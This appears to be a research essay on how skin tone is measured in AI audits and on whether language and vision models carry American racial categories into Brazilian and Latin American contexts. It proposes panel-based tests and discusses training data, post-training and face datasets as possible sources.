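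Newer work shows how coarse individual ratings are. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) assembled 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One annotator rated everyone on the Monk scale, and two more rated a sample of 1,000 people, following a ten-page protocol with instructions to ignore race and lighting. Pairs of annotators chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time but were within one shade 88% of the time. Random guessing would give about 10% and 28%. A difference of one shade between two people therefore means little. Averages over many people are more reliable, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

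### Measuring tone from a photograph

Software could in principle remove the differences between raters. A typical program finds the face, selects the pixels that show skin and converts their colours into CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different to the eye. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness (L\*), its position between green and red (a\*) and its position between blue and yellow (b\*). The program then either matches the average colour to the nearest swatch on a scale or calculates a number from it. The usual number is the individual typology angle (ITA):

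ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) ÷ b\*) × 180 ÷ π

Lighter skin has a higher angle. For skin with a lightness of 65 and a b\* of 18, the angle is about 40 degrees. If the same person steps into the shade and the lightness in the photograph falls to 55, the angle drops to about 16 degrees, although their skin has not changed. The formula also leaves out a\*, so it ignores how red the skin is.

Lighting is the largest problem. Matias and colleagues warn that a person with the darkest tone on the Monk scale can look like a 3 in very strong light. Cameras and backgrounds also shift the colours. Photographers can control these conditions in a studio with calibrated equipment, but most of the face photos that AI developers use come from the web.

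Selecting the skin in an image also causes errors. Schumann and colleagues tried a method from earlier AI research that picks out skin by colour and matches its average colour to the nearest Monk swatch. The method included some background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. They then drew boxes around clear patches of skin by hand, but the matches were still inaccurate.

Models trained on human ratings do better, though tests can exaggerate how much. When Matias and colleagues let photographs of the same people appear in both training and testing, their model chose the exact shade about 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 36% on people it had never seen, which suggests that it had learned to recognise individuals. A version they trained on one group of people and tested on another was exactly right 43% of the time and within one shade 87% of the time. On another research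 team's photographs, those figures fell to 27% and 70%.

In a study of 45 people, mostly with intermediate tones, *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* also found mismatches between the shade people chose for themselves and the shade software calculated for them. The paper attributes the mismatches to human perception, but the uncalibrated swatches used in both methods could also be a cause.

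### Tone in audits of AI systems

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He asked each generator for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times per phrase, which produced 3,200 images.

Balestri's software first evened out the contrast and used the brightest background pixels to correct for the colour of the light. It then removed the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, averaged the most common remaining skin colours and matched the result to the nearest swatch on each of the three scales.

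For the prompt "a person", GPT's faces had an average Monk tone of 3.5, and Gemini's had an average of 5.1. About 94% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. A separate program labelled about 96% of all faces white, so a count of racial labels alone would have made the two systems look nearly identical.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from skin. Gemini mostly drew women and GPT mostly drew men, and Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush and other warm-toned make-up, which darkens the measured colour. His correction also changes the lightness he wanted to measure, and he checked the corrected pictures by eye instead of testing the method on real people of known tone.

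The audit also shows that scores from a shared scale aren't always directly comparable. Balestri reversed the PERLA palette's numbering, so higher numbers mean lighter skin. GPT's average of about 9 therefore means light skin in his results but would mean very dark skin in a Latin American survey. Anyone who combined the two without noticing the reversal would draw the opposite conclusion from the correct one.

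Testers also use skin tone to study vision-language models. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) showed five small, openly available models 1,440 real faces grouped by Monk tone, along with other faces grouped by race, age and gender. They asked the models whether each person had any of 100 invisible traits, such as loyalty, and worded each question in five ways. The models were generally more likely to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive ones to people with lighter skin.

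The direction of that result matters more than the bias scores, which ranged from 98 to 100, where 100 is the most biased. The score counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings produces a statistically significant difference between groups, however small. If the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would still score about 23. The faces in each group could also differ in hair, features or lighting, so the models may have been responding to something other than skin tone.

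### Whether tone can replace race

There is a strong case for using skin tone when a tester wants to compare countries. Telles (2017), in *Multiple measures of ethnoracial classification in Latin America*, reports that census questions and categories affected both a country's apparent racial composition and how much inequality researchers found. A skin-tone palette can stay the same while census forms change. Skin tone also suits research on discrimination, because strangers can react to a person's colour without knowing what they wrote on a form.

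But race depends on more than skin colour. In Brazil, hair also affects the race people declare, and schooling and region affect the race employers perceive. A tester who used skin tone instead of race would miss these factors, along with the languages and communities that make someone Indigenous.

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, argue that researchers should not use skin tone as a proxy for race, because tone varies widely within racial groups and no tone belongs to only one of them. They measured the lightness of faces from three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and counted 60 or below as dark. The two newer versions gave "multiracial" people dark skin on average. Yet the paper interprets this as hypodescent, even though faces generated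 for a plain "person" also averaged about 58 in both versions. A finding of hypodescent would need evidence of the race that viewers assign to the faces, and lightness alone does not provide it.

People with the same skin tone can also identify differently by country. The darkest Panamanians, for example, are far more likely than the darkest Dominicans to call themselves Black. A tester could therefore hold tone constant by showing a model the same faces, naming a different country each time, and comparing its labels with those that local raters choose. If the model called the darkest faces Black equally often for Panama and the Dominican Republic while local raters did not, it would be applying one country's rule, or a rule of its own, to both.

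## What it would mean for a model to inherit a classification system

A model that applied one rule to faces from both Panama and the Dominican Republic would be making a mistake, but the rule would not necessarily be American. The claim that a model has inherited the American classification system is more specific, and it can mean at least five things.

Most of the examples below involve Marina, a hypothetical teacher from Belém, in the Amazonian state of Pará. She has brown skin, a Black grandmother and an Indigenous grandfather, and she declares herself parda.

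### Five things the claim could mean

A model may have learned only American categories. For example, a user might ask, "Quais são as categorias de cor ou raça do censo brasileiro?" (What are the colour or race categories of the Brazilian census?), and get a list of white, Black, Asian, Indigenous and Latino people. The question names Brazil, so ambiguity about the country would not explain the error. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of captioned web images, uses a labelling scheme with the same limitation. The scheme lists Brazil under "Latino", along with Argentina, Haiti and Jamaica.

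Models plausibly have gaps in their knowledge. The Brazilian non-profit Alana (2026) tested chatbots on Brazilian music and found error rates of up to 77% on a general question, 87% on questions about Black artists and 98% on questions about Indigenous artists. But a model is much more likely to have read about the census categories than about a little-known musician.

A model may instead have learned the Brazilian categories but use American ones by default. For example, it fills in "latina" when a user writes "Preencha o campo 'raça' na ficha da Marina" (Fill in the "race" field on Marina's form), but "parda" if the user also mentions the Brazilian census.

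Such defaults are common outside race. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, such as what the emergency phone number is. The questions did not name a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, although it matched a correct local answer only 26% of the time.

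A third possibility is that the model uses local words but applies the American one-drop rule, which counts anyone with known African ancestry as Black. For example, a user writes, "Marina tem uma avó negra. Qual é a cor dela no censo?" (Marina has a Black grandmother. What is her colour in the census?), and the model replies, "Preta, porque tem ascendência africana" (Black, because she has African ancestry).

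The answer "negra" would be harder to interpret, because the legal category includes pardos. Rocha and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of pardos did not consider themselves negros, so a model that calls Marina negra may be following Brazilian law but contradicting how most pardos see themselves. Translation adds to the confusion. *Racial Inequalities in the Health Establishment Access to the Treatment of COVID-19*, a study of Brazilian patients, translates the legal category as "Black/Biracial". A model that shortened this to "Black" would seem to be applying the one-drop rule.

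The model may also attach American stereotypes to local groups. For example, a user might ask, "Escreva um conto sobre uma família parda de Belém" (Write a story about a parda family from Belém), and get a story about relatives who crossed a border illegally and fear deportation. That plot reflects an American stereotype of Latinos and has little to do with what Brazilians assume about pardos in Pará.

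Finally, the model may bring up race where an American might and a local speaker would not. For example, a teacher in Mexico might write, "Escribe una carta de recomendación para mi alumna Lucía" (Write a recommendation letter for my student Lucía), and get a letter that praises Lucía's success "como mujer de color" (as a woman of colour). *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models often used words such as "heritage" and "culture" when describing themselves as non-white personas. The prompts had already signalled the persona's group, so this finding does not show how often models raise race unasked.

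A model can do one of these things without the others. It could correctly record Marina as parda and still write the deportation story. It could reason from her grandmother to "preta" but never mention race in a recommendation letter, or get every category right and mention race in every letter. Ignorance of Brazilian categories and a default to U.S. ones are the hardest to tell apart, because both would produce "latina" on Marina's form. Naming Brazil separates them, because a model that knows the Brazilian categories should then use them.

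### Two rival explanations

A model's answer can look American without coming from the American system of racial classification. The model may instead assume that a person is white when nobody mentions race. Balestri draws on scholarship that describes whiteness as unmarked in this way.

There is some evidence that models treat white as the unmarked category, the one assumed when no race is given. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), four models judged whether street scenes looked unsafe, with and without a racial persona in the prompt. Adding a white persona changed the share of scenes they called unsafe by only about −2 to +3 percentage points, while adding a Native American persona raised it by 6 to 38 points, depending on the model. It is less clear whether different models share the same unmarked person. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study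 of AI companions, found that models largely agreed on how minority personas should behave but differed on what an unmarked persona looks like.

A model could learn to prefer the label "white" from Portuguese or Spanish text too, so this preference is not specifically American. It can also conflict with the one-drop rule. A model with this preference will classify a light-skinned woman with a Black grandmother as white, although the rule would classify her as Black.

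The other possibility is that the model copies local prejudice. *SESGO* (2025), a bias test in Spanish, uses racist sayings about Black and Indigenous people that circulate in Latin America. A model that endorses one of them may have learned it from local speakers. Evidence of American influence would have to come from stereotypes that are common in the United States and rare in the country concerned. The stereotype that Black men are dangerous can't provide this evidence because it exists in both places.

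Prejudice can affect racial labels as well. Antunes et al. (2023) found that Brazilians who scored higher on a prejudice scale needed to see more Black features before they called a face Black. Agreement with Brazilian raters is evidence about whose categories a model uses, but it does not make the model fair.

### A decisive test

The most useful cases are people whom American and Brazilian raters label differently, because the model cannot agree with both. Chen, de Paula Couto and colleagues (2017), in *To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)*, provide a way to find such cases by showing participants in both countries pictures of multiracial children. According to *Black, white or multicultural* (2017), a University of Utah press release, they told participants that the child's parents were both Black, both white, or one of each. This information influenced the Americans' labels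 but not those of the Brazilians, who went by appearance. In a second experiment, Brazilians relied more on skin tone and Americans more on other facial features.

These results suggest two kinds of test case. Americans should be more likely than Brazilians to call a light-skinned child with one Black parent Black or multiracial, and to call a brown-skinned child with two white parents white. A tester needs both kinds to rule out a simple bias toward "white". With 50 of each, a model that always answered "white" would match the Brazilian raters on the light-skinned children and the American raters on the brown-skinned ones. It would match the American raters in 50 of 100 cases, which looks balanced, but separate counts would show 0 matches for the light-skinned children and 50 for the brown-skinned ones.

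The test would have four steps.

1. Panels in both countries label the same photographs and family descriptions as white, multiracial or Black.
2. The tester keeps the cases where each panel has a clear majority and the two majorities differ. New raters then label these cases again, since some disagreements in the first round will be due to chance.
3. The model labels every case in English and in Portuguese. In each language, the prompt names no country, Brazil or the United States.
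4. The tester counts how often the model sides with each panel and records refusals and mixed answers separately.

In *What is socially constructed about race?* (2026), Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi have already used panels in this way, though without a model. They asked 88 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States to label the same 24 faces, and the labels differed by country even though the researchers had left out faces not typical of their racial group. For a Brazilian version, photographs could come from *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a face recognition dataset with self-declared race or colour.

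*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives the reason to vary language and country separately. In one example, GPT-4o answered in Japanese that pumpkins are orange, but correctly said green when the question mentioned Japan. The paper tested models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Most models did at least 10 percentage points better with an English question that named the country than with a question in the local language that did not. Portuguese may be a particularly weak cue to the country, because most multilingual models treat it as one language without explicitly modelling the differences between Brazil and Portugal (*P3B3*, 2026).

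Veselovsky and colleagues also found that a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. Prompts that name no country must therefore avoid "parda" and "IBGE", which would identify Brazil, so the panels and the model choose between white, multiracial and Black.

The next table uses invented numbers. It shows how many of 100 disputed cases a model labels the same way as the US panel, assuming it matches the Brazilian panel on the rest.

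| Prompt language | No country named | Brazil named | United States named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 70 | 25 | 84 |
| English | 78 | 28 | 88 |

Naming Brazil in a Portuguese prompt moves 45 cases from the American label to the Brazilian one. A model that knew only the American system could not make that change, so the 70 reflects a default, not ignorance of the Brazilian system. The language of the prompt matters much less. With no country named, the Portuguese and English results differ by 8 cases, which could be chance in a sample this size.

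If the count had stayed near 70 after the prompt named Brazil, the model might not have known the Brazilian system, or it might have known the words but applied the American rule to them. To find out which, the tester could ask the model to define parda, then offer the Brazilian census categories as options and change the family description while keeping the same photograph. If the model defined parda correctly but changed its label when the description of the grandparents changed, it would be applying an ancestry rule to Brazilian words.

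The remaining 25 cases are ambiguous, because the model may be bad at reading faces. The tester can check this with people whom both panels label the same way. If the model makes about as many mistakes on them, the 25 are weak evidence of American influence. One reason to check is that Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, when their prompts named the country, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

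A model might reply "parda, or Latina in the United States", so mixed answers need their own count. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models added an unnecessary American answer to a correct local one in 17.5% of responses and replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5%. Refusals can also distort the result. In Veselovsky and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context.

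This test covers only labels. To test for stereotypes and the salience of race, a tester could vary language and country in the same way but would have to examine stories and letters. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country made stories more stereotyped, so a model could label Marina correctly once the prompt mentioned Brazil but also write a more stereotyped story about her.

### Hard cases

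Suppose a Brazilian living in Boston asks a language model in Portuguese which race to put on a form. The right categories depend on the form's purpose, not on the user's language or nationality. A Massachusetts hospital form calls for the American categories, and a form for a federal university in Brazil calls for the Brazilian ones. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that anyone using racial classifications should ask who is classifying and for what purpose.

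There may be no single right answer when a Brazilian who has returned from the United States asks a model only "Qual é a minha raça?" (What is my race?). For *Race on the Move*, Joseph interviewed 49 such returnees, most of whom had lived in Massachusetts, Connecticut or New Jersey. One of them, Fernanda, thought of herself as black, but other Brazilians saw her as white or light morena, and people in the United States took her for Latina. Roth suggests that migrants switch between the racial schemas of different places, but Joseph thinks they probably combine them. People like Fernanda should be left out of the main count, because neither panel is a suitable standard for them.

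A Portuguese prompt can also call for American categories. The answer to "Quem foi o primeiro presidente negro dos Estados Unidos?" (Who was the first Black president of the United States?) is Barack Obama, although Joseph notes that Obama would be pardo in Brazil. A model that rejected the question for that reason would be applying the Brazilian system to American history. The test should include such questions so that a model cannot score well by using Brazilian categories whenever a prompt is in Portuguese.

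Raters within one country disagree too. Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023) describes a study in which researchers asked 215 children from the Chicago area and their parents whether a multiracial face looked more like a white face or a Black one. White children chose Black more often, Black children chose white more often, and parents tended to do the same. The majority view of a US panel could therefore depend on its racial makeup.

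*Cross-cultural perceptions of racial ambiguity* (Wiswall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares hypodescent and ingroup overexclusion, the tendency to keep ambiguous people out of one's own group, as explanations for how people label racially ambiguous faces. The Chicago results fit overexclusion better, since hypodescent would lead both groups of children to choose Black. A tester who recruited only white Americans could easily confuse the two.

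Brazilian panels have a similar problem. Rocha and colleagues asked 440 people from 16 states to classify 32 people from photographs. Participants from the North and Northeast were stricter about who counted as white and less likely to call pardos with African features negros. A panel in Belém and a panel in São Paulo could therefore each disagree with Americans, but about different people.

Requiring a clear majority hides some of this disagreement. A tester could instead score each answer by how popular it was in each country:

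lean = % of US raters who chose the model's label − % of Brazilian raters who chose it

If 80% of the US panel and 30% of the Brazilian panel called a man Black, the answer "Black" would score +50. An answer equally popular with both panels would score 0. The tester should also report when the panels gave their ratings. Freeman and colleagues measured a shift towards darker categories in Brazil, so a model's answers could match an older Brazilian panel's ratings but not a newer one's, even if the answers had not moved closer to American ones.

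## How American categories can get into a model

Comparing a model's labels with those of American and Brazilian panels could show that they match the American ones more closely, but not where the model learned them. The right fix depends on the source. For example, adding Brazilian text to the training data will do little good if the American labels come from a collection of labelled faces.

### Pretraining text

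The simplest explanation is that models learn from far more English than Spanish or Portuguese. Much of their training text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages, English made up about 41% of the pages in the March 2026 crawl, nearly nine times the Spanish share and 16 times the Portuguese share.

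Developers filter and reweight this text, so a finished training set can be more lopsided than the crawl. *MrBERT* (2026) discloses the training mix for a family of encoders, language models that analyse text instead of writing it. The mix has 57 English tokens (words or pieces of words) for every Portuguese one. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026), which compiles an archive from 1.36 billion articles, shows that news is less skewed.

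| Text collection | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in the March 2026 crawl | 41.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Tokens in one disclosed training set | 67.4% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| News articles, 2016 to 2026 | 37.3% | 9.9% | 2.0% |

Estimates of English's share of the web vary widely. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at 20% of pages, while W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at almost half of all websites. The text that developers collect for training matters more than either figure.

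Developers also have a reason to keep the share of other languages small. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Multilingual data made up only 4% of its pretraining text, and about half of that was in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian and Romanian. The developers found that adding some languages lowered the model's scores on English and Chinese tests, although Romance languages did less harm than most.

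Not all English text is American, and web addresses often don't show which country a text comes from. Common Crawl found in 2025 that 55% of the addresses it collected had generic endings such as .com, which do not identify a country. Lazzaroni and colleagues used better clues, including publishers' headquarters and contact pages. They traced 301 million news articles to American outlets and counted 507 million in English. If all the American articles were in English, they would make up about 59% of the English-language articles. That share would be higher if any of the 226 million articles that the researchers could not trace to a country were also American.

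Outlets in Spain published 39 million of the articles in the same archive, compared with 24 million from Argentina and 18 million from Mexico, so Spanish text is not mainly Mexican or Colombian. Brazil is not among the top 15 countries, so it has fewer than 14 million articles in the archive, less than a twentieth of the American total. These figures count articles by where the publisher is based, and an American newspaper can report on race in Brazil. But it will often use American terms, or explain *parda* to readers who don't know the word.

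The larger amount of English training text is still, by itself, a weaker explanation than it seems. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so it should mostly continue a Portuguese sentence as people writing in Portuguese do. Suppose that 95% of the training passages that mention someone's race are in English and use American categories. The other 5% are in Portuguese, and 90% of those use Brazilian categories while the rest use American ones. American categories then appear in 95.5% of all the passages but in only 10% of the Portuguese ones. A model that learned each language's usage separately would use Brazilian categories for most Portuguese prompts.

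In a crawl of 2.7 billion pages, roughly the size of Common Crawl's March 2025 release, a 2.5% share for Portuguese is nearly 70 million pages. That is almost certainly enough for a model to learn the word *parda*, so Portuguese's small share is more likely to affect which categories a model uses by default than which ones it knows.

The best test would be to train several models that differ only in their mix of languages. If models trained on a larger share of Portuguese used American labels at least as often in reply to Portuguese prompts, the amount of English would not be the main cause. Comparing models built in Latin America with American ones is a rougher test, because they differ in many other ways.

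### Concepts shared between languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues found American answers in half of language models' responses to questions asked in languages other than English, which suggests that what a model learns in one language affects what it writes in another.

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which successive layers update using the surrounding words. Training tends to give similar lists to words that writers use in similar ways, even across languages. In Portuguese, *médica* appears near words for hospitals and patients, much as "doctor" does in English. Developers strengthen these links with translated text. *MrBERT* lists 3.8 billion tokens of translations, and *Every Activation Boosted* describes adding parallel texts specifically to align languages.

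Shared representations between languages let a model use a fact it learned in English to answer a question in Portuguese. If *negra* and "Black" have nearly the same internal representation, what the model has learned from American writers about who counts as Black may also affect how it uses *negra*. *Parda* has no English equivalent, so its representation might end up close to "brown", "mixed", "Black" or "Latina", depending on the texts and translations in the training data.

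In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for representations of race inside three small open models: Llama 3.1 (United States), Mistral (France) and Qwen 2.5 (China). They used two sets of English text, machine-written toxic statements about minorities and sentences from hospital notes. For each set they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a racial group from the model's internal numbers. The probe gives each group a direction, *w*, a list of numbers that shows which internal pattern goes with that group.

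The researchers then searched the last four layers for neurons, individual units that each add their own list of numbers, *v*, to the model's internal state. They ranked the neurons by how closely *v* pointed in the same direction as *w*:

similarity = (w · v) ÷ (length of w × length of v)

A similarity of 1 means the two lists point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. To interpret a neuron, Hu and colleagues checked which words it made more likely.

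In Qwen and Mistral, single neurons favoured both "Black" and 黑, the Chinese character for black. This is direct evidence that the models use some of the same neurons for English and Chinese, but those neurons may represent the colour rather than the racial category. One of the Qwen neurons also favoured 黑色, which means the colour black.

Other neurons had more recognisably American associations. One in Qwen favoured "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation", and one in Llama favoured "Mississippi" and "Louisiana" along with "Jamaica" and "Caribbean". Llama's direction for Latinos pointed towards "BORDER", which fits the stereotype in the story about a parda family that fears deportation. Qwen is a Chinese model, so its "Harlem" neuron suggests that American associations can also reach models built outside the United States.

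The American categories in these results came from the datasets, so the results don't show that the models sort people this way on their own. A probe trained to separate Black, Asian, Latino and Native American texts can only return those four groups. Hu and colleagues also kept only the neurons whose words clearly matched the group they were looking for. A search with Brazilian texts might just as easily have found a neuron for Salvador, the largely Black capital of Bahia.

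The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect answers. They asked the models to guess patients' race from clues such as language or country, then reversed the effect of selected neurons. Reversing the neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common wrong label, so these neurons influence which label a model chooses. The rise in correct answers is less impressive, because all the patients were white and the prompt offered only White, Black and Asian, so ruling out one wrong answer left just two options.

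A Brazilian version of the experiment would train a probe on Portuguese sentences about people who are *preta*, *parda* and *branca*, and check whether *parda* has its own direction. Researchers could then suppress the neurons for the English word "Black" and ask in Portuguese about Marina, the teacher from Belém with a Black grandmother. If the model called her *preta* before the suppression and *parda* after it, the English concept would have been influencing the Portuguese label. If nothing changed, shared representations would be a less likely cause of the label.

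### Post-training

Post-training can make a model much more likely to give an answer that raters only modestly prefer. Suppose 100 raters compare the answers "Latina" and "mixed, or *parda* in Brazil" to an English question about Marina's race that names no country. If 90% of the 80 raters in the United States and 20% of the 20 raters in Brazil prefer "Latina", then 76% of all the raters prefer it.

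A common method converts this result into a reward for each answer. The gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.76 ÷ 0.24), or about 1.15. Training then raises the chance of the better-rewarded answer while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.5, it now answers "Latina" 91% of the time. If β is 0.25, it does so 99% of the time. The Brazilian raters were a fifth of the panel, but their preference almost disappears from the answers. The same pattern could then appear in the model's Portuguese answers through concepts shared between languages.

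The effect depends on the question not naming a country. If raters also compared answers to questions that named Brazil, and most preferred *parda*, the model could learn which label to use for each country. Post-training of this kind would change the model's default category without erasing what it knows about Brazil.

Written guidelines and safety data can also bring American categories into a model. Hanna and colleagues point out that researchers on fairness in algorithms often take their groups from the "protected classes" of anti-discrimination law, which in the United States include race, colour and national origin. Hu and colleagues used toxic statements from ToxiGen, a dataset whose target groups include Black, Asian, Latino, Mexican and Native American people. Training a model to reject insults against these groups would protect people who need it in the United States, but the list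 includes Mexicans as a minority, which they are not in Mexico, and has no group for pardos. Bias benchmarks can have a similar influence if developers train models to do well on them.

Public training material is heavily English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) measured the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. By volume, 57.4% of the data was in English-only datasets, 0.2% in Spanish-only datasets and 35% in multilingual ones. English datasets made up 79.4% of all downloads but 67.6% of those in November 2025. Over the same periods, the share of downloads going to multilingual datasets that include English rose from 11.8% to 20.1%. These figures are only a rough guide to what shapes a commercial chatbot, because they cover data for every purpose and large companies also use private data.

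Some evidence also suggests that developers don't simply neglect these languages. *M-GATE* places Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese among the languages that receive dedicated post-training and evaluation from every major frontier lab. That work should improve a model's grammar and tone, but it will not necessarily teach the model Brazilian categories. An American example about "people of color" still uses an American category after a developer translates it into excellent Portuguese.

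Isolating the effect of post-training requires testing the same model before and after it. Hu and colleagues studied only models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their results cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of earlier training. If the earlier version preferred American labels just as strongly when it completed Portuguese sentences, post-training would not be the source. A stronger experiment would train two copies of the model under the same guidelines, one with raters in the United States and the other with raters in Brazil.

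### Labelled face datasets

Models that handle images can learn racial categories from photographs that people have labelled by race. Developers train face classifiers on these photographs and may then use the classifiers to label or balance other image datasets, so one team's categories can spread beyond the original dataset.

FairFace, a widely used collection of face photos by Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo, has seven racial labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Each face gets one label, and none is for people of mixed descent.

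The Latino label is the strangest of these from a Latin American point of view. It treats Latino as an alternative to White and Black that annotators can supposedly see in a face. Annotators must either put a Black Dominican and a white Argentine in one group, as American civil rights reports did, or classify them as if they were not Latino. A classifier with these seven options cannot label Marina *parda*, no matter how many Brazilian faces it was trained on.

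Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial labels mean the same thing in different face datasets. They took the four categories that FairFace shares with three other datasets (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian), trained one classifier on each dataset, and had each classifier label faces from all four. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 93% on new faces from a classifier's own dataset, and averaged 72% to 81% on the other three. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the labels overlap a good deal across datasets, but their boundaries differ.

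To find out why, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset usually agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, although those trained on parts had each learned from only a third as many faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets contain conflicting rules for assigning race. That is plausible, but the average gain in agreement was only 3% to 9%. Parts of one dataset also contain similar photographs, which could make their classifiers agree even if every annotator followed the same rule.

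Khan and Fu collected between 27 and 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups and measured how much the four classifiers agreed on the race of each face.

| Ethnic group | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Across the four datasets, the classifiers agreed most on the category Black, but they agreed far less about Ethiopians than about Gambians. Khan and Fu suggest that the datasets reflect a narrow idea of what a Black person looks like, perhaps because many of the photographs come from the United States, where most people of African descent have roots in West or Central Africa. They did not check where the photographs came from, and the samples are small. Still, the difference between Ethiopians and Gambians would be hard to explain if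 "Black" simply meant African ancestry.

Khan and Fu warn that spreading racial categories through datasets is "a potentially dangerous form of cultural export". Rich countries produce most of the datasets, whose categories are then used outside the society in which they made sense. New datasets often reuse old ones, which spreads the categories further. Khan and Fu note that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil, but the labels in a face dataset don't show this.

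Their experiments support only part of this warning. They show that datasets contain rules that a classifier can learn, and the paper traces the usual categories partly to the US census. But if the datasets had all adopted one American system unchanged, the classifiers trained on them should have agreed more. The comparison also left out FairFace's Latino label and included no ethnic group from Latin America.

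Researchers could more easily test how American categories get into a vision-language model. They could train two copies on the same captioned pictures, add FairFace labels to one copy's training data, and test both on faces that Americans and Brazilians label differently. If both copies gave the same labels, the captions would be a more likely source of any American ones.

### Official definitions in research

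Researchers often use American administrative categories, partly because these are common in American life. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier work on how the 1977 federal standard spread to every level of government, and from there to schools, non-profits and many large companies. Researchers who use American records therefore often get data in which people are already sorted into these categories.

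The best-known dispute about fairness in algorithms began with such records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The sheriff's office had classified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. Jeff Larson, a ProPublica journalist, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county decided each person's group. Hundreds of later papers cited the investigation, and many examined the program's errors, but few examined the racial labels.

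Researchers also write official definitions directly into prompts. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer maths questions as middle school students who were good or bad at the subject. Some prompts also gave the student a race, using US Department of Education definitions to reduce the risk of the researchers adding their own biases. As in the federal standard, the definitions of African American and white students depended on origins, and the Hispanic one covered people of Spanish culture or origin "regardless of race".

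These definitions suit American students but would be hard to apply to Brazilian ones. Because they set no minimum amount of ancestry, the woman in Rio de Janeiro state who said she had a foot in the slave quarters "but I'm white" could fit both the African American and the white definition. The definitions rely on ancestry, but they aren't a one-drop rule because they give neither category priority. A model would have to choose between them, perhaps by following American usage. The Hispanic definition is also unclear for Brazilians because it mentions South Americans but then refers to "other Spanish culture", and Brazil's main language is Portuguese.

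A prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, so this practice changes a model only if someone later trains on the resulting answers. More immediately, it limits what researchers can learn from those answers. When a researcher tells a model to be "Hispanic" and supplies the American definition, an American-sounding answer shows that the model followed the instruction. To learn which categories the model would have used on its own, the researcher has to leave categories out of the prompt.

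### Whether labels harden race

All of these routes turn race into a fixed label, a value in a column next to a person's age and postcode. Hanna and colleagues object that this makes race look like a natural property of individuals, when it is a product of history, institutions and relations between groups.

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes how racial labels can sustain inequality. Institutions assign people to racial categories, and people in different categories end up in different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs, which give them different opportunities. The resulting statistics make the categories look like real differences between kinds of people. A model trained on those statistics can repeat the cycle by treating the groups differently.

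Removing the labels is not a solution because, as Benthall and Haynes accept, people need them to detect unequal treatment. COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. ProPublica had to know which defendants were Black to make that comparison. Latin American governments lost the information needed for such comparisons when they stopped counting people of African descent.

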